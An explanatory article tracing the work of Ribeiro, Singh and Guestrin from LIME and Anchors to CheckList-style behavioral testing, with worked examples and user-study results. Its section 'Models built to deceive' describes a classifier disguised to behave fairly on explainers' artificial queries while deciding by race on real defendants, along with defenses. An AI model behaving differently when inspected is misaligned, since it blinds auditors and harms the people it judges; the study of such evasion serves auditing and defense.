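# From LIME to Anchors and CheckList: the turn from feature attribution to behavioral testing

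## Explaining a prediction and testing a model

Feature attribution and behavioral testing are two ways of studying a machine learning model through its inputs and outputs. Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as each word of a sentence, a number for its contribution to the model's output. Behavioral testing checks whether the model's outputs on a chosen set of inputs meet an expectation set in advance. Between 2016 and 2020, the computer scientists Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin moved from feature attribution to behavioral testing. Their systems LIME and Anchors explain single predictions, and CheckList, which they built with Tongshuang Wu, tests language systems.

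Most of their examples come from natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs for human language, and many involve sentiment analysis, where a program labels a review positive, negative or neutral. A program that sorts inputs into classes like these is called a classifier. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier to fit a large collection of texts that people have already labeled, so nobody has to write its rules by hand.

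### Good scores on held-out data

Before training a classifier, developers usually set aside some of the labeled texts. After training, they run the classifier on these texts and measure the share it labels correctly, called its held-out accuracy. This test catches a classifier that has merely memorized its training texts, but not one that relies on an accidental pattern found throughout the collection, because the texts set aside contain the same pattern.

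In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in an old archive of internet discussion groups. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but its predictions were based partly on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same archive, so a classifier that relied on "Posting" scored well on them too, but the word would not help it classify a letter or a magazine article. Removing the message headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

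The group repeats this complaint in later work. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains that developers usually gather test data the same way as training data, and so overestimate how well a model will do elsewhere. *Beyond Accuracy*, the CheckList paper (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), adds that a single overall score gives little help in finding where a model fails or how to fix it. All of these papers propose supplementing held-out accuracy rather than abandoning it.

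### Two questions about one sentence

Most readers would take the sentence "The food is not bad" as mild praise. Suppose a classifier gives it a 0.85 probability of being positive, and someone wants to know why. One way to find out is to delete a word and run the classifier again. A deliberate change like this is called a perturbation. The figures below are invented but plausible.

| Input | Probability of "positive" | Change |
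|---|---|---|
| The food is not bad. | 0.85 | |
| The food is bad. | 0.05 | −0.80 |
| The food is not. | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| The is not bad. | 0.84 | −0.01 |

A crude feature attribution scores each word by how much the predicted probability drops when the word is deleted: 0.80 for "not", 0.40 for "bad" and 0.01 for "food". "Bad" counts as positive only because "not" precedes it. The scores add up to 1.21, more than the probability they are supposed to account for, because "not" and "bad" work as a pair and both scores include their joint effect. LIME is less crude because it fits a weighted sum to many such deletions at once, but any method that gives each word one number has to divide the effect of a pair somehow.

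The other question is whether the classifier does what it should. To test this, the tester decides what the output should be before running the classifier. For "The food is not bad", the tester could reasonably expect "positive or neutral", which Ribeiro and colleagues allow for the nearly identical "The food is not poor." Replacing "food" with "service" should not change the label, and adding "The waiter was rude" should not make the output more positive. CheckList has a test type for each of these three kinds of expectation.

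Feature attribution doesn't show whether a prediction is correct. If a classifier labels "The food is not bad" as negative, the scores may show that "bad" pushed the prediction toward negative, which is a useful clue, but a person still has to notice that the label is wrong. A behavioral test detects the error but doesn't identify its cause. Passing is also ambiguous, because a classifier that has only learned "not bad" as a stock phrase will pass but may fail on "The food is not awful". Testers therefore write many variants of a sentence.

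### Black-box access and the quality of an explanation

Both procedures need only black-box access, which means they can send a model inputs and read its outputs without seeing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal activity. Ribeiro and colleagues required this of any explanation method, since it lets one method work with every classifier, including types not yet invented. It also lets outsiders explain or test commercial models. A company that sells sentiment analysis over the internet will answer queries but will not normally hand over the model. However, the results depend entirely on which inputs someone thought to try.

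Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. It is easy to confuse with plausibility. If the classifier above really responded to length and called every short sentence positive, an explanation that credited "not" and "bad" would satisfy most readers and would be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, so they ask for local faithfulness, a match on inputs close to the one being explained. They also ask that a person be able to understand the explanation, which rules out a list of several hundred weights. These demands conflict because a shorter explanation leaves more out.

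A reader of a locally faithful explanation does not know where the neighborhood ends. Someone who has seen the scores for "The food is not bad" might conclude that "not" pushes this classifier toward "positive", and so expect "The food is not good" to be classified as positive too. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) raises this objection to LIME, the same researchers' earlier system, and addresses it with rules. In this example, a rule might be that if the sentence contains "not" and "bad", the classifier's output is "positive".

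Precision and coverage measure how good such a rule is. Precision is how often someone who applies the rule to new inputs correctly predicts the model's output, and coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies. Suppose a program generates 1,000 variations of the sentence that keep both words. If the classifier labels 970 of them positive, the rule's precision is 97%. If the program generates another 1,000 variations without that restriction and 40 happen to contain both words, its coverage is 4%. A rule that requires the entire original sentence would have perfect precision but hardly any coverage, while one that requires only "not" would apply far more often and probably be wrong far more often. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the Anchors paper, also counts the reader's effort against a rule and uses the rule's length as a rough measure of that effort.

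Precision here describes how the model behaves, not whether it is right. "If the post contains 'Posting', the output is atheism" could be a very precise rule for the newsgroup classifier, but the classifier would then be relying on a word that has nothing to do with atheism. Precision and coverage also depend on how the program generates its variations. A rule that holds when random words replace the rest of a sentence may hold less often for sentences that customers write.

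Ribeiro and colleagues also measure precision for people. They count the inputs for which a person confidently predicts the model's output, and how many of those predictions are correct. They argue that someone who is often confident and often wrong can hardly claim to understand the model.

### Testing a program without reading its code

The idea behind behavioral testing is much older than its use on language models. Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing* appeared in 1979, and a review by Faught (2002) describes it as a seminal work that covers the black-box test design of its day. The University of Auckland's lecture slides *Black box testing* (2015) quote Myers's advice to be "completely unconcerned about the internal behavior and structure of the program". The tester works from the specification, which states what the program is supposed to do, and looks for cases where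 the program does something else.

Myers's best-known exercise is to write tests for a program that reads three whole numbers as the sides of a triangle and reports whether the triangle is scalene (no two sides equal), isosceles (two equal) or equilateral (all equal). A tester who tries 3, 3, 4 should also try 3, 4, 3, because the programmer may have compared the first side with the second and the second with the third, but forgotten to compare the first with the third. The tests should also include zeros, negative numbers, and lengths like 1, 2, 4 that cannot form a triangle. Myers supplied 14 questions for grading a set of tests, and he reported that highly qualified professional programmers averaged 7.8.

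Testers cannot try every input, so they divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try a few from each, preferably near the edges. If a program accepts whole numbers from 3 to 10, 2, 3, 10 and 11 are better choices than four numbers from the middle.

The Auckland lecturer tried the triangle exercise and wrote down 1, 2, 3 as a scalene triangle. Myers does not count it as a triangle because it would be flat. Writing the test had exposed a gap in the specification. Language has many similar ambiguities, such as whether "not bad" is praise or merely neutral, and a sentiment classifier usually comes with labeled examples rather than a specification. Whoever tests its behavior therefore has to write down expectations that its developers may never have stated.

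The term "behavioral testing" comes from this tradition. The CheckList paper introduces it with a citation to Beizer's *Black-Box Testing* (1995), which covers techniques for testing whether a system behaves as desired and conforms to a specification.

### When nobody knows the right output

All of this assumes that the tester can tell a correct output from an incorrect one. Software engineers call a procedure for this a test oracle, and for some programs no practical oracle exists. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, discuss a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the program's route exists, but in a large network, checking that no shorter route exists is about as hard as the original problem.

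They get around this by running the program again on a related input. If every link in the network works in both directions, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*, whatever that distance is. For any stop along the route, the shortest distances from *x* to the stop and from the stop to *y* must also add up to the total. They show a faulty program that overwrites a distance it has already found even when the new one is longer. Its answer for one pair of points looks reasonable, but the follow-up queries expose the error.

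*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) defines a metamorphic relation as a relation among several inputs to a program and the corresponding outputs. A program that computes sines should return the same value for sin(12) and sin(π − 12), and anyone can check this without knowing the sine of 12. The relation need not be an equality. For example, adding a keyword to a search query should never increase the number of results.

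Programmers had used identities like the one for sine before 1998, in numerical software and fault-tolerant systems. Segura and colleagues credit the 1998 report with extending the idea to relations of any type. Chen and colleagues began that report with a slightly different aim, which was to create new test cases from the ones a program had passed, because testers tended to ignore them.

A broken relation shows that at least one of the outputs is wrong, though not which one. Wrong outputs can also satisfy the relation. For example, a program that returned zero for every distance would pass both of the route checks above.

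Applied to language, the method lets a tester use unlabeled text. "The food is not bad" and "The service is not bad" should get the same label, and the tester does not have to know which label that is. Ribeiro and colleagues say metamorphic tests inspired the two CheckList test types that compare outputs before and after a change. The identity for sine is a theorem, but a tester has to judge whether swapping one noun for another preserves sentiment, and that judgment is sometimes wrong. For example, "The beer is cold" is usually praise, while "The room is cold" is usually a complaint.

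### The authors and the sequence of papers

Ribeiro was a doctoral student at the University of Washington, advised by Guestrin and Singh, according to the biography on Data Skeptic's podcast page *Anchors as Explanations*. All three listed that university as their affiliation when they published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. "Model-agnostic" means that the method treats any model as a black box. By the time Anchors appeared in 2018, Singh had moved to the University of California, Irvine.

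Later in 2018 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin turned from explaining predictions to searching for errors. Their adversarial rules make small wording changes, such as "What is" to "What's", that preserve the meaning of a question or review but change the model's output. Their 2019 paper *Are Red Roses Red?* examined whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. A system that answers "red" when asked the color of a rose should not then answer "no" to "Is the rose red?"

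CheckList followed in July 2020, with Wu, also at the University of Washington, as second author. It won the Best Overall Paper award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In UC Irvine's *Sameer Singh Wins Best Paper Award at ACL 2020* (2020), Singh says the puzzle that prompted the work was that NLP models were more accurate than humans on various datasets, even though researchers knew the models were worse than humans at many of the same tasks.

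## LIME: explaining one prediction with weighted words

LIME deletes random sets of words from a text, runs the classifier on each shortened copy, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. The weight on each word is its score in the explanation. The sum only has to approximate the classifier on texts close to the original.

### The algorithm

For a text classifier, the program takes six steps.

1. It lists the distinct words of the text and gives each one a switch, 1 for present and 0 for deleted. The classifier may turn words into long vectors that nobody can read, but the explanation refers only to the switches.
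2. It makes several thousand altered copies. For each copy it draws at random how many words to delete, and then which ones.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the class of interest, such as "positive".
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so a copy that lacks one word counts for more than a copy that lacks most of them.
5. It chooses *K* words with Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights. A strong penalty holds every weight at zero. As the program relaxes the penalty, words enter the sum one after another, and it stops at *K*.
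6. It fits the sum again using only those *K* words and no penalty, because the penalty shrinks the weights.

The same procedure works on images if each switch controls a patch of similar neighboring pixels, which LIME turns gray instead of deleting. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a photograph of an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network had labeled "electric guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was understandable. That explanation took around ten minutes. Explaining a prediction from a text classifier made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the text.

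### The formula

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimization:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input and f is the classifier, so f(x) is the probability it gives to the class of interest. A text generator has no such single output, so attribution for it requires further choices. G is the family of simple models that LIME can use as explanations, and g is one of them. L measures how poorly g approximates f near x, Ω measures how complicated g is, and πₓ defines "near". "Argmin" means the g that minimizes the total in brackets, and ξ(x) is that g, which serves as the explanation.

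In LIME as published, G contains only weighted sums, and L is a weighted squared error:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each copy z, z′ is its row of switches, and g(z′) adds up the weights of the words that are still present. The standard software also adds a constant, the intercept. The squared difference between f(z) and g(z′) is the error on that copy, and πₓ(z) is the copy's weight:

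πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

This formula is an exponential kernel with width σ. D is a distance, and for text it is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. If σ is small, the weight falls quickly with distance and only copies very close to the original matter, while a large σ gives nearly all copies about the same weight.

Ω is zero if g uses at most *K* words and infinite if it uses more, which rules out long explanations. Finding the best *K* words exactly would take too long, so LIME approximates them with Lasso.

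LIME is less local than its name suggests. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) shows that, in the standard software, a copy's weight depends only on the share of distinct words it has lost. By the paper's formula, at the default width, a copy has a weight of 0.98 if it has lost a tenth of its words, 0.50 if it has lost half, and 0.02 if it has lost nine tenths. LIME is equally likely to delete any number of words, from one to all of them, so about half of the copies have lost more than half of their words.

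### "Not bad" as a weighted sum

In another invented example, a new classifier scores a review in which only "not" and "bad" matter. Keeping or removing each word gives four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best weighted sum gives "not" a weight of +0.35 and "bad" a weight of +0.15, with an intercept of 0.175.

| Words present | Classifier's probability of "positive" | Weighted sum | Miss |
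|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 0.675 | −0.225 |
| "not" alone | 0.3 | 0.525 | +0.225 |
| "bad" alone | 0.1 | 0.325 | +0.225 |
| neither | 0.4 | 0.175 | −0.225 |

The weight for "bad" is 0.15 because the classifier's average output is 0.5 with the word and 0.35 without it. This difference averages two opposite effects. When "not" is present, adding "bad" raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9. When "not" is absent, adding "bad" lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1. Someone who reads only the explanation will think the classifier treats "bad" as mildly positive, which is wrong for every review that contains "bad" without "not".

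The error comes from using a sum, and drawing more samples doesn't help because there are only four copies to draw. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the samples and showing the user the result, which in this example would be a clear warning.

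The sum is also wrong for the text it is supposed to explain, where it gives 0.675 instead of 0.9. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME systematically fails to reproduce the model's output at the input being explained. They propose methods that force the sum to be exact there. In the "not bad" example, that would change the weights to +0.5 and +0.3, and the misses on the other three copies would grow to 0.3 each. Koriche and colleagues likewise report that LIME sometimes fits the samples better overall. Their explanations did better on a different measure, whether inputs that the explanation scores alike also get similar outputs from the model.

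### Choosing which predictions to show

Each LIME explanation covers one prediction, and few people would read thousands of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, which selects a few predictions whose explanations together give a view of the whole model. The user sets a budget *B*, the number of explanations they are willing to read.

The program explains every text in a collection and puts the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs, into a table with a row for each text and a column for each word. It then gives each word an importance, the square root of its column's total. A word that helps explain many predictions gets a high importance. The value of a selection is the combined importance of all words that appear in at least one chosen explanation:

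c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ, over every word j with a nonzero weight in some text in V

V is the set of chosen texts and Iⱼ is the importance of word j. A word counts only once, however often it appears, so a second explanation that also uses "Posting" and "Host" adds nothing to the first.

Finding the best selection is computationally hard, so the program repeatedly adds whichever text increases the value most until it has used up the budget. The value has diminishing returns as the selection grows. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the step-by-step method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

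### Known answers and human readers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by using classifiers whose workings they already knew. They trained decision trees and simple regression models on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the models used, with both types of model and both sets of reviews. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the word that contributes most to the prediction, did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often changes nothing.

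This is good evidence that LIME finds the right words, at least for simple models, but not that it gives them the right weights, because the measure ignores weights. LIME would score 100% in the "not bad" example.

For the experiments with people, Ribeiro and colleagues returned to the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting". They trained a second version after removing by hand many of the words that would not help outside the newsgroups, then tested both on 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity.

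| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by held-out accuracy would choose the original classifier, which does little better than chance on the web pages. The researchers recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts, 100 for each version of the experiment. The workers saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. They were good at picking the cleaned one, and did best when the explanations came from LIME and submodular pick chose the posts. They also did well with word lists from the greedy method, so some of the benefit came from seeing any sensible list of influential words, and LIME's own contribution is the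 improvement beyond that.

Other workers improved the original classifier by marking words that it should not use. After each round, the researchers retrained it without those words and showed the new explanations to more workers. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier and removed about 200 words on average when submodular pick chose the posts. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers never saw those pages or knew about them.

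In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of huskies and wolves to see whether people would notice the flaw. They selected 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to detect snow.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Each saw ten predictions. The classifier got two wrong, labeling a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

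The change is large for such a small group. The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The flaw was also easy to find with LIME, because snow occupies its own patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the contrasting example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Graying out patches cannot reveal that the model relies on the tone, because the tone covers the whole image.

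### Different runs, different explanations

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same text can give different explanations. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs. For one newsgroup post about cryptography, it chose the same informative words every time, including "crypto". For some other posts, the chosen words varied or had little to do with the topic. They also ran LIME on an imitation of COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, and the explanations hardly changed between runs.

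They also tested LIME on artificial data in which different features mattered in different regions. LIME often missed the features that mattered near the input and instead picked those that separated the regions from one another. In one region, LIME found the correct features when it sampled ten times closer to the input.

LIME's explanations are more stable when it uses more samples. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) used LIME to explain classifiers built on BERT and two similar language models. They compared explanations made with the default 5,000 samples to those made with other numbers between 1,000 and 7,000. The explanations were 82% and 84% similar on average for two collections of texts, but only 71.5% for film reviews, which are longer. They also argued that earlier critics had greatly overestimated LIME's instability by using just 500 samples.

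Small changes to the text can also change the explanation. In one example from Burger and colleagues, a classifier diagnosed peptic ulcers from a patient's description. They changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint", from the symptom "joint pain", dropped from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

Results on other kinds of data are mixed. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports that over ten runs on each of 100 images, LIME's rankings of the ten most important patches agreed closely, at 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tabular data, *ITL-LIME* (2025) found agreement scores of 0.79 and 0.87 between runs of LIME in two of its tests, and perfect agreement for variants that use real records instead of random ones. Agreement alone is a weak standard, since a method can give the same wrong explanation every time.

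### The width of the neighborhood

The kernel width is a harder problem than random variation because drawing more samples doesn't resolve it. In the "not bad" example, suppose the original keeps a sample weight of 1, but copies without one of the two words get 0.5 and the copy without either gets 0.1. The weight of "bad" then rises from +0.15 to +0.42. If the copy without either word counts for almost nothing, the weight of "bad" rises to +0.6. The classifier is the same in each case, and each value is correct for its own weighting of the copies.

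Mardaoui and Garreau found that even the sign of a word's weight can change with the width. In their example, "came" had a negative weight at a narrow width and a positive one at the default. They know of no principled way to choose the width. For tabular data, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzed a model that computes ten times one feature minus ten times another, so the two matter equally. At one width, LIME gave them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. At about half that width, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

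How much the width matters depends on the data. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tried five widths from 15 to 35 (the software's default is 25). LIME's faithfulness score ranged from 67 to 79 on film reviews, but only from about 78 to 81 on social media posts labeled for hate speech.

The same mathematical work also contains the best defense of LIME. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that its weights converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, although the guarantee requires an unreasonable number of samples for long texts or narrow kernels. For simple models, those values make sense. If a model checks whether a text contains "food", or both "about" and "everything", LIME gives those three words large weights and all others small ones. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that for linear models on tabular data, each weight is proportional to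 the model's sensitivity to that feature, so features the model ignores get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. These results show that LIME's output is not arbitrary, but they cover simple models that hardly need explaining.

### Models built to deceive

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to cheat, an assumption that *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, including Singh, 2019) dropped. SHAP, a related method, divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. Both methods query the model with artificial inputs that often look unlike real ones. A dishonest company could therefore supply a model that discriminates against real people but behaves well whenever it receives an artificial input.

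Slack and colleagues demonstrated this on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, with a classifier that decided by race alone. Before the disguise, LIME identified race as the reason. Afterwards, it ranked a meaningless feature first for every held-out defendant, though the classifier still decided by race. Changing LIME's kernel width made no difference. The disguise also worked on data about crime in US communities and on German loan applications. It was somewhat less effective against SHAP. When it used two meaningless features, it removed race from first place in SHAP's explanations for only 67% of the defendants.

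This is a serious objection to using LIME to audit a company that has something to hide, but it matters much less to developers looking for honest mistakes in their own models. The disguise also works only on inputs that look artificial. An auditor who took real records, changed only the defendant's race, and compared the outputs would probably have found the bias.

Several replies accept the diagnosis and try to make the samples more realistic, including *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) and *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021). The second paper reports that better-generated samples make the deception ineffective. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) adds a way to detect the deception and repair the explanation. It found SHAP easier to defend than LIME, and acknowledges that it fixes only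 one shortcoming of methods that researchers have also found inconsistent and unfaithful.

The problem also arises in text, because deleting words leaves fragments such as "The food is not." that may be absent from the classifier's training data. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces the fragments with fluent rewrites by a language model and weights each one by its similarity to the original in both wording and meaning. The linear fit stays the same. A drawback is that the explanation now also depends on which rewrites the language model happens to produce.

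LIME now has many variants. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that cited LIME by January 2025. It sorts LIME's known problems into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, and notes that fixing one can make another worse. *ABLE* (Lei, Kacker and Kuhn, 2026) presented a replacement in August 2026 at KDD, the data-mining conference where LIME had appeared ten years earlier, arguing that methods like LIME still "suffer from instability and poor local fidelity".

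Better sampling and a well-chosen kernel width would make LIME more stable and harder to fool, but readers still would not know which other sentences the weights apply to. This gap led Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin to explain predictions with rules.

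## Anchors: rules that hold a prediction fixed

LIME doesn't show which other inputs its weights apply to, a problem Ribeiro and colleagues call "unclear coverage". They also object that readers have to add up the weights in their heads. Their next system, Anchors, replaces the weights with a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model's prediction almost always stays the same, however the rest of the input changes. The anchor for "This movie is not bad" is that the text contains both "not" and "bad". If either word is missing, the reader knows that the rule doesn't apply. The idea was already in the subtitle of the 2016 workshop paper *Nothing Else Matters*, which includes the phrase "identifying prediction invariance".

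### Precision, coverage and the widest rule

Let x be the input and f(x) the label the model gives it. (For LIME, f(x) was a probability.) A rule A is a set of conditions that x meets, and A(z) is 1 if another input z also meets all of them and 0 if it doesn't. D is the perturbation distribution, meaning the procedure that generates variations of x. D(z|A) is the same procedure restricted to variations that meet the rule. Then:

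prec(A) = average over z from D(z|A) of [1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0]

cov(A) = average over z from D of A(z)

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Many rules may qualify, including one that repeats the whole input, so they look for the anchor with the largest coverage. Since the program can only estimate precision from samples, it has to allow for a small chance δ of being wrong:

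maximize cov(A), subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The goal in the workshop version was to find the shortest rule with high enough precision. The two goals are similar, because adding a condition can only reduce the number of inputs a rule applies to.

The review in which only "not" and "bad" matter shows how this differs from LIME. If the classifier labels a text positive when the probability is above 0.5, only the version with both words is positive. If the program keeps each word half the time, the four versions are equally common.

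| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 1/4 | 1 |
| Contains "not" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Contains "bad" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Contains "not" and "bad" | 1 | 1/4 |

Only the last rule reaches 0.95, so it is the anchor. Unlike LIME's positive weight for "bad", the anchor can't mislead a reader about reviews that contain "bad" without "not", because it doesn't apply to them. However, it doesn't show that "bad" on its own gets the most negative score.

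### Searching for an anchor

A sentence of 20 different words has about a million possible rules, and estimating the precision of each one takes many queries to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore build rules up from nothing:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every variation.
2. Extend each current rule by one condition, in every possible way.
3. Estimate the precision of these candidates and keep the best ten.
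4. If any of the ten is an anchor, compare its coverage with that of the best anchor so far and remember the wider one.
5. Go back to step 2, dropping any candidate whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor. Stop when no candidates remain.

Beam search keeps several candidates at each step. A search that kept only one could never undo a bad early choice, such as starting with the condition that looks best alone when the best pair doesn't include it.

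Most of the computation is in step 3. Sampling every candidate the same number of times would waste queries, because some rules are obviously poor after a few samples while others are nearly tied. The researchers treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler trying to find which of several slot machines pays best in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull generates one variation that meets the rule and runs the model on it. The pull wins if the label is the same as for the original input.

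The Anchors method compares candidate rules with an existing algorithm called KL-LUCB, which keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each rule's precision. To find a single best rule, the algorithm repeatedly samples two candidates: the one with the highest estimated precision and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε (0.1 in the experiments) above the first's lower bound. The workshop version used the same idea with the looser Hoeffding bounds.

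In the "not bad" review, the first round would give estimates near 1/2 for "not" and "bad" and near 1/4 for every other word. Because "not" and "bad" are equally good, more sampling could never separate them, so the algorithm needs a tolerance. Both words go on to the second round, where together they keep the label every time.

The program must then gather strong evidence that the rule's precision is above 0.95. If the rule's true precision were exactly 0.95, the chance that 59 variations in a row kept the label would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. An unbroken run of about 60 is therefore good evidence for a single rule. The actual requirement is somewhat stricter because the program checks many rules, each repeatedly.

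Explanations in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Larger models take longer to explain because every sample requires another query. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) used Anchors to explain film-review labels from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3, and each explanation took 513 seconds on average. They reduced this to 59 seconds by storing half-built rules from earlier inputs, swapping in the most similar words from the new input, and continuing the search from there. The resulting rules were about one word longer.

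### Anchors for other kinds of models

The method needs only a label to hold fixed, so Ribeiro and colleagues could apply it beyond sentiment. For a program that labels parts of speech, the anchor for calling "play" a noun in "I went to a play yesterday" was that the previous word is a determiner, such as "a". For a loan model, a credit score of 649 or less was enough to fix the prediction that a loan would go bad. A model trained on records of released prisoners predicted re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offenses whose crime was not against property. The researchers concluded that using this model for bail decisions would be unfair.

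Some anchors were suspiciously short. One system, shown a photograph of a dog and asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", answered "dog". The anchor was the single word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked what floor the picture showed. *Nothing Else Matters* has a similar case, in which "many" was enough to produce the answer "2". A list of word weights might have included "What", but it would not have shown that the rest of the question hardly mattered.

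### Simulated readers and 26 students

Ribeiro and colleagues first compared the two methods with simulated readers, who applied each explanation to records other than the one it was made for. The comparison used data on income, re-arrest and loans, with three types of model for each. For the income data and a model made of 400 decision trees, anchors gave the right prediction 96.2% of the time when they applied, while a reader who used LIME's weights on every record was right 81.0% of the time. Across all nine combinations, this precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% for anchors and from 65.7% to 81.0% for LIME.

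Using LIME on every record is careless, so "Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" also simulated a reader who answered only when LIME's weights gave a clear enough prediction. It set the threshold using the test answers, which a real reader couldn't do, so that both methods had the same precision. LIME then covered more of the income records (for the tree model, 20.2% against 9.7% for anchors), and anchors covered more of the loan records (28.4% against 9.1%). Anchors therefore had no general advantage in coverage over a well-calibrated reader of LIME, but readers didn't have to calibrate anything to use them.

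A single anchor usually covers few records, but a well-chosen set covers many more. For the tree model on the re-arrest data, one anchor covered 4.8% of records on average, while ten anchors chosen by submodular pick covered about half.

The user study included 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. On the income and re-arrest data, they saw ten predictions without explanations and then tried to predict the model's output on ten new records. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after two. They were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision in the table is the share of the students' predictions that were correct. The last column is precision multiplied by the share of cases they answered, which is roughly the share of all cases they got right.

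| Data and explanations | Precision | Cases answered | Seconds per prediction | Correct, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 44% |
| Income, one LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 61% |
| Income, one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 43% |
| Income, two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 71% |
| Income, two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 54% |
| Re-arrest, none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 | 53% |
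| Re-arrest, one LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 | 54% |
| Re-arrest, one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 | 24% |
| Re-arrest, two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 | 46% |
| Re-arrest, two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 | 43% |

People with anchors predicted quickly and, in every condition but one, were right at least 93% of the time. The exception was the income data after two anchors, where precision fell to 87.4%, slightly below LIME's 89.9%. The students also predicted a question-answering system's answers about two photographs, with precision of 93.0% and 98.9% using anchors and 57.5% and 76.3% using LIME. For the first photograph, they did slightly worse with LIME than with no explanation.

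However, anchor users answered fewer cases in every comparison. Out of all cases, LIME users got more right on both tabular datasets and both photographs. Whether this matters depends on how harmful a confident mistake would be. After one explanation on the income data, LIME users were confidently wrong in about 28% of cases and anchor users in none, which is a strong argument for anchors if someone will act on the answer. After two explanations, both groups were wrong in about 8% of cases, and LIME users were right more often.

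### Long rules, conflicting rules and unusual inputs

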